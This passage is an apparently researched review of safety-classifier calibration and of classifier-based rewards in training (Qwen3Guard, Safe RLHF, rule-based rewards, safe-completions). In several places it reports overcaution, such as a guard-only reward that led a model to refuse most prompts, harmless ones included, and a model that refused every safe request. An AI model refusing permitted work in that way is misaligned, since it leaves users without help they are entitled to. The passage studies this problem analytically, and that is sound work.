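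Rewording a sentence can change a safety classifier's confidence. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) describe a classifier that gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. They also tested six classifiers on responses and their paraphrases. When the original response was given a 25% or lower probability of being safe, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, compared with fewer than 1% when the original was given 75% or higher.

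Some of those reversals may be correct, because a paraphrase that softens an insult ought to get a different score. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and also checked whether they kept the original meaning. In a test against human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted were close in meaning by the study's standard.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all versions of a response similar scores. This cut ECE by up to 40% and usually raised accuracy slightly, although the training used no safety labels. They also tested temperature scaling, which rescales a finished model's confidence. It can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't change any verdict. They report that it makes verdicts more consistent, and for ShieldGemma the share of ambiguous responses with a reversed verdict fell from 50% to 3%. That share must have fallen because the rescaling moved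 many responses with stable verdicts into the "ambiguous" range.

### When the label is itself a narrow vote

All these tests treat the benchmark's label as the truth. Suppose that a benchmark contains many requests like the one about the lock, each of which 60% of people would call unsafe, and that a classifier gives every one of them a 60% probability. Its measured calibration then depends on how many people voted on each label:

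| People voting on each item | Items labeled "unsafe" | ECE of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.08 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.38 |

Although the classifier matches public opinion exactly, it looks more underconfident as the developer hires more people to vote on each label. With 101 voters, a classifier that always reported 98% would look perfectly calibrated. Most of the benchmarks above don't publish vote shares with their results, so nobody can tell how much of a guard's ECE comes from disputed labels.

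Baan and colleagues object to this reliance on the majority label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, add that ECE uses only the probability of the most likely answer and ignores how the model divides the rest. This second objection doesn't apply to a safe-or-unsafe classifier, because the probability of "unsafe" determines the probability of "safe". The problem for such a classifier is the use of the majority label as the reference point.

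The obvious alternative is to compare the prediction with the vote share. Researchers use the squared distance, which is a form of the Brier score, or the KL divergence from the votes to the prediction. For an item with a 60–40 split whose majority label is "unsafe", the measures give:

| Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Gap from the majority label | Squared distance from the vote share | KL divergence |
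|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.18 |

The gap from the majority label ranks the three predictions in the opposite order to the other two measures. KL divergence rises especially fast as a prediction approaches certainty, because it heavily penalizes assigning almost no probability to a view many people hold.

These measures need several votes per item, and the observed share is still only an estimate. For an item on which raters would split 60–40, even a perfect prediction has an average squared distance from the observed share of 0.048 with five votes, and about 0.002 with 104, the number of ratings per conversation in DICES. A developer with only one vote per item can still compute the ordinary Brier score against those votes, although it will be higher for every model.

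ECE is still useful where a written policy settles the case and an expert has applied it. The operator has to decide whether p in the threshold formula is the chance that a text violates the policy or the share of people who would call it unsafe. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the policy clearly allows a text that 30% of people would call unsafe. The operator should let the text through under the first definition and block it under the second.

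### Rescaling confidence after training

The cheapest remedy for a badly calibrated classifier is temperature scaling. It divides the scores of the verdict words by a single number, T, before turning them into probabilities:

P(unsafe) = σ(gap / T)

Here σ is the logistic function. With T = 2, a gap of 4 gives a probability of 88% instead of 98%. A T above 1 moves every probability toward 50% without changing how the texts rank. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest loss on a set of labeled examples.

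Liu and colleagues used XSTest, a small set of safe and unsafe prompts, to choose the temperature T for each guard. This lowered the original Llama Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest itself, but only from 28.5% to 26.3% on average across all the prompt benchmarks. On responses, average ECE fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. A temperature chosen on one dataset evidently does little to improve calibration on others. Na reports a better result for ResponseGuard, whose ECE fell from 4.3% to 1.5% with a single temperature.

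The researchers also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labeled data. It divides each label's probability by the one the guard model gives that label for a blank input, then rescales the results. This slightly lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for five of six guard models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. That cut its ECE to 0.1% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, but raised it to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation.

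A developer with several votes per item can choose T to match the vote shares instead of the majority labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared the two methods, though not on safety data. It used photographs of objects and pairs of sentences, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. In all nine cases, the temperature that matched the votes was higher, about 1.3 times as high for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentences. Matching the votes lowered the Brier score by only 0.003 on average for photographs, where people mostly agree, and by 0.079 for sentences.

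Some of the gain for sentences may come from choosing the vote-share temperature on sentences like those used for testing, rather than from using the votes. Dogah chose that temperature on half of the test set, which contains unusually ambiguous sentences, but chose the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set.

In Dogah's test of the smallest language model on one set of sentences, fitting to the votes improved the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.140 but worsened the ECE against majority labels from 0.091 to 0.130. A developer who looked only at ECE would have rejected the better fit. Both measures improved in the other five tests with sentences, because those models were too confident by either standard.

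No single temperature can separate disputed items from clear ones. Suppose a classifier has a gap of 4 both for the lock request and for a request that everyone calls unsafe. A temperature of 9.9 would lower the classifier's confidence on the first request to the correct 60%, but it would also lower its confidence on the second to 60%.

### Is retraining necessary?

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of the remedies on data about harm. The team used Instagram comments that most annotators had judged to be cyberbullying. Five people had rated each comment's severity, and all five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments. The team trained small classifiers to predict "mild", "moderate" or "severe", then tested both a temperature and a map with 12 adjustable numbers. The map recombines the three predicted probabilities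 after training and can correct each level separately.

The table gives the Brier score against the vote shares, added up over the three levels. The last column is the share of the possible improvement, given that nobody can predict five votes perfectly:

| Training and adjustment | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
| Majority labels, temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
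| Majority labels, map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Majority labels, map fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Vote shares, no adjustment | 0.155 | 62% |
| Vote shares, map fitted to vote shares | 0.137 | 70% |

Half of the possible improvement came from a single temperature that used no information about disagreement. Fitting the map to vote shares instead of majority labels lowered the score by another 0.020. Both versions used the same comments, which makes this comparison cleaner than Dogah's. The adjusted majority-label model did slightly better than a model trained on vote shares without adjustment, so a developer who already has a classifier can get most of the benefit without retraining it.

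Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this, because the models trained on majority labels and on vote shares had similar macro-F1 scores (the average F1 over the three levels) of 0.685 and 0.696. Their unadjusted Brier scores were much further apart, at 0.294 and 0.155.

The result holds less well elsewhere. The team repeated the test on ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse directed at chatbots, and on EPIC, which asks whether a text is ironic:

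| Dataset | Temperature | Map fitted to vote shares | Training on vote shares, plus adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comments (harm) | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| ConvAbuse (harm) | 27% | 22% | 32% |
| EPIC (irony) | 63% | 63% | 67% |

On ConvAbuse, the other dataset about harm, even the best method achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. Temperature scaling achieved 27%, which is most of what any method achieved there but contradicts Bisharat and colleagues' statement that it recovers most of the gap on all three datasets. Training on vote shares gave a small extra gain every time. But on the 487 Instagram comments whose majority label was "severe", which a moderator would least want to misjudge, it gave no clear benefit once both models had the map.

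Neither adjustment nor retraining made the models much better at identifying comments that divide people. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was about 0.12, whether the model was trained on majority labels or vote shares, and adjustment raised it only to 0.14. The model's uncertainty detected disputed comments with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The models had learned that people usually disagree, so they predicted a moderate split for almost every comment. Their errors were largest on comments where all five annotators agreed.

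Low confidence was still useful for deciding which comments to send to a moderator. When the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence went to moderators, the model matched the majority label on 77.0% of the rest. Adding perfect knowledge of how much the annotators disagreed raised this only to 77.2%. But this test counts agreement with the majority as success, so it doesn't help an operator who wants a moderator to review every comment that divides the public.

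Retraining worked better in experiments on other tasks. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared training the same small classifiers on vote shares and on majority labels for sentence pairs, politeness and photographs. Training on vote shares lowered the KL divergence from the votes by 13%, 16% and 32%. The abstract gives 32% as the average, but these figures average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and stayed about the same on the other two tasks. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on the sentence pairs, which is better than on the Instagram comments but still weak.

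However, Singh and colleagues didn't adjust the majority-label models after training. On the Instagram comments, temperature scaling alone removed most of the difference between the two kinds of model, so it might also provide some of these gains without retraining. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a 2026 paper on tasks where people give ratings, reports that training on the full spread of ratings greatly reduces the need for later adjustment. The Instagram results agree with that, since the map improved the majority-label model's Brier score by 0.150 but the vote-share model's by only 0.018.

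Collecting several votes per example can also improve a model simply by correcting wrong labels. Pavlovic and colleagues asked about six people to judge each image in a set of handwritten digits. The majority vote differed from the original label on about 3% of ordinary digits and 33% of artificially blended ones. A fair test of training on vote shares therefore has to compare it with training on the majority of the same votes, not on the old labels. In that comparison, vote shares improved accuracy slightly, but their larger benefit was better calibration on difficult images. Safety datasets need the same control, because relabeling difficult prompts from WildGuardMix changed the labels of more than a quarter of them.

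None of these experiments recalibrated a guard model such as Qwen3Guard on vote shares for "safe" and "unsafe". The Instagram and ConvAbuse tests come closest, but they used much smaller classifiers and graded the severity of abuse. Recalibrating a guard model would need little data. On the Instagram comments, a map fitted to one vote per comment did as well as one fitted to all five (both had a Brier score of 0.146), because single votes average out to the vote share over many comments. For two verdicts, a similar map needs only two numbers, a temperature and an offset that shifts every score toward "safe" or "unsafe". The 350 conversations in DICES should be enough to fit both.

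## Safety labels used as training rewards

When a developer uses a safety classifier's verdicts as a training reward, wrong verdicts change how the policy answers everyone who asks similar questions, whereas a wrong verdict from a classifier used as a filter affects one conversation. Training also moves the policy toward whatever scores best, and refusing is usually the easiest way to be labeled safe.

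### How a binary penalty teaches refusal

Suppose the policy can answer the lock request in three ways. The developer flags any answer that more than 20% of people would call unsafe, and the classifier predicts those shares perfectly. A flagged answer gets a reward of 0, and any other answer gets its helpfulness score:

| Answer | Helpfulness | People who call it unsafe | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
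| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 60% | 0 |
| How locks work in general, and how to get a locksmith's help | 0.7 | 30% | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 |

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always refuses, even though the careful answer is far more helpful than a refusal and 70% of people consider it safe. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that writes each of the three answers a third of the time, the best policy refuses 58% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 21% of the time. The careful answer and the full instructions both have a reward of 0, so training doesn't favor one over the other.

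### A guard model as the reward

Alibaba tried an even simpler reward on Qwen3-4B, a small chat model. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labeled both the model's reasoning and its final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. "Controversial" answers therefore received 0, while a refusal could receive 1. All the training prompts were harmful, and Alibaba kept only those for which some but not all of eight sample answers were safe.

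Alibaba also tested a hybrid reward, which starts from a helpfulness score, h, that a separate reward model provides:

- unsafe reasoning or answer: −10, or h if that is lower
- refusal: −5, or h if that is lower
- anything else: h

A refusal still usually beats an unsafe answer, but a safe answer that engages with the request can beat both. These are the results when the model answered without reasoning first:

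| Training | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard verdict only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

Of the 2,210 test prompts, 2,000 were harmful, so a high refusal rate can be appropriate. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless ones.

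The hybrid reward nearly eliminated refusals, but the measured loss of safety depends on the judge. WildGuard labeled 1.9% of the hybrid model's answers unsafe, while Qwen3-235B labeled 13.5% unsafe. The hybrid formula also seems to penalize only "unsafe" verdicts, so an answer labeled "controversial" keeps its helpfulness score. If so, Alibaba changed how it scored refusals and controversial answers at the same time, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

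### A harm score as a constraint

A developer can instead learn a separate score for harm and limit that score during training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. Annotators also labeled each response safe or unsafe, using the 14 categories from BeaverTails. Separating the questions raised agreement from 61.7% for a single overall preference to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety.

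The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harm comparisons and the safety labels together train a cost model, which gives each response a harm score, C. If response 1 is the more harmful of the two, the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁ × C₁) − ln σ(s₂ × C₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term ranks the two responses. The other two terms push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, which makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe.

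The comparison preserves some information that the labels discard. If annotators label both the general explanation of locks and the full instructions "unsafe", the two responses get the same sign, but the comparison still gives the instructions a higher cost. Like other hard labels, however, the sign terms don't record how strongly annotators agreed, so a 3–2 vote and a unanimous one both produce +1.

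Policy training then solves a constrained problem:

maximize: average reward, subject to: average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer sets d, and a higher value makes the safety requirement stricter. In practice, training maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost. The method raises λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the average is under. With a lower λ, further caution improves the training objective less, so the policy has less incentive to refuse borderline requests.

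Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average cost instead because the stricter rule was hard to train with. The average can meet the limit even when some responses fail seriously. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which meets the limit when d = 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. Later methods, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarizes, require a high probability of meeting the limit or constrain the whole distribution of costs.

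The share of the model's responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training, and annotators also found the model more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared this method with subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. Very high and very low multiples improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable λ. They also tried using a safety classifier's raw score as the cost, which improved harmlessness much less than the cost model did. That is some of the best evidence that graded comparisons of harm add useful information to binary labels, though a GPT-4 model judged the results.

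### Rules for different kinds of refusal

A developer can also write down what a good answer looks like for each kind of request. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI policy under which the model should comply with safe requests, give a brief "hard refusal" to requests for criminal advice, and give an empathetic "soft refusal" to users who ask about ways to harm themselves.

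A language model grades each answer on simple yes-or-no statements, such as whether it contains an apology or judgmental language. The reward combines the probabilities that the statements are true with an ordinary helpfulness score:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

OpenAI chose the weights, w, by ranking sample answers according to the policy and minimizing this loss for each pair:

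loss = max(0, 1 + reward of worse answer − reward of better answer)

The loss reaches zero once the better answer's score is 1 higher than the other's, so training no longer pushes the scores further apart, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would continue to do so.

The team compared this method with training on safety ratings from experienced annotators. Their first attempt with the annotators' ratings produced a model that refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe training prompts included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up just 1% of the comparisons, but that was enough to cause the problem. The team fixed it by adding a badly rated refusal to every safe prompt. Members of the team then judged the final models:

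| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With annotators' safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the model trained with rules and 91.7 for the one trained on annotators' ratings. But this score treats a needless refusal as about as bad as a harmful answer. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chats, the model trained with rules produced disallowed content about 4.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on ratings. An operator worried about severe harm could reasonably prefer the model trained on ratings, which is more cautious.

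The rules also depend on sorting each request into the right type. Human labels disagreed with the automatic labeler on 15% of the training prompts it marked for compliance. A disputed request, such as the one about the lock, could be labeled either way. The policy also has no type that allows a partial answer to a request for criminal advice.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced such partial answers with GPT-5 in 2025. It had trained an earlier model, o3, to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the change with a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The earlier model gave full technical details when the question sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when slightly different wording made it sound dangerous.

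The new method, safe-completions, scores the answer instead. One score, s, runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance. Another, h, measures helpfulness, and it can be high for a refusal that offers useful alternatives. The reward is:

reward = h × s

Suppose that, for the lock request, the full instructions have a safety score of 0.4, the careful answer 0.9 and the refusal 1. Their rewards are 0.40, 0.63 and 0.10. With β = 0.1 and the same reference model as before, the best policy gives the careful answer 90% of the time, full instructions 9% of the time and a refusal less than 1% of the time. In this example, the graded reward makes both refusals and full instructions rarer than the binary penalty does.

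The safety score measures how serious a violation is, not how many people would call the answer unsafe.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal behavior. The test is now whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so the model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms. The model should still refuse if a user clearly states an intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

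To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, safe-completions improved safety on requests with unclear intent and kept it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior:

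| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

Comparing the first two rows is more informative than comparing GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many other ways. Even there, OpenAI changed both the sample answers for fine-tuning and the reward, so the test can't show how much the graded safety score contributed. Safe-completions also slightly increased the share of unsafe answers to clearly malicious requests about illegal behavior, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

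Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale, and a refusal that offers useful alternatives scores up to 3, so most of the gain probably came from better refusals.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main safety measure and applies it to an agent's actions as well as its words. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. But the company has also trained Astra to refuse more readily when it has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits for users under 18, so the same question can get different answers depending on who the user appears to be.

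Other work suggests that the problem isn't solved. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched versions of the same task and found that they could look safe on average but change their behavior after a minor rewording. Some also gave abstract answers that were unsafe despite leaving out details. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a small model to consider the harmless readings of an ambiguous request before it answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged but makes refusals more explanatory and constructive.

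### How model judges treat disputed refusals

Many of these methods use a language model to grade answers, and such judges may be biased too. Zhang and colleagues tested one on MultiPref pairs in which one response complied, the other refused, and annotators disagreed about which was better. The judge chose the complying response in 68.4% of pairs and the refusal in 18.4%, and called the rest ties. Using this judge as a reward would teach a policy to comply with disputed requests, whereas Alibaba's guard-only reward taught its policy to refuse them.

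The exact percentages match 26 wins, seven losses and five ties, so the test may have included only 38 comparisons. If so, the 68.4% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Zhang and colleagues also don't report what share of annotators preferred the complying response in these pairs. If most did, the judge's choices may simply reflect the majority preference.

When both responses were refusals, the judge usually preferred the one that recommended professional help or suggested a solution. It also chose refusals with judgmental language 65% of the time, although Mu and colleagues' rules treat such language as a fault. There seems to be no published replication with newer judges, so we don't know whether current models share these preferences.

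### When a firm line makes sense

A graded reward can make a small violation worthwhile. With OpenAI's formula, an answer with full helpfulness and a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.70, more than the careful answer's 0.63. That tradeoff may be acceptable for advice about locks, but not for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon.

By the formula for classifier thresholds, if a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the operator should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Even the best-calibrated guard in the *Safety Reconstructed* comparison had an average calibration error of almost nine percentage points, so operators shouldn't trust such a model to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. Refusing a whole category of requests is then safer than relying on the score. Disagreement among ordinary annotators is also a poor reason for leniency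 here, because many of them can't recognize a dangerous technical detail.

A strict rule also blocks legitimate researchers, and safe-completions may reduce this problem. In OpenAI's controlled comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risks, the model trained with safe-completions was about as safe as the one trained to refuse, and its helpfulness score was roughly half a point higher. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer to these prompts, a grader rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3.

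A model can learn to follow rules from a binary penalty without learning to refuse. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained a policy on tasks with rules that a program could check, and breaking a rule reduced the reward for the task. Both compliance and useful work improved. In one pair of tasks, the model made nine outside requests under the stricter limit and 17 under the looser one, where it completed more of the work without breaking a rule.

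Every task in that experiment had an allowed way to finish it, and doing the work earned more than giving up. Alibaba's hybrid reward also uses fixed penalties, but it penalizes refusals too, so the model rarely refused. A binary penalty is therefore most likely to cause needless refusals when a refusal earns as much as a useful answer, or when the classifier flags every useful answer. The classifier might do this with the lock request, because no program can check whether a general explanation of locks is harmful, and people disagree about it.
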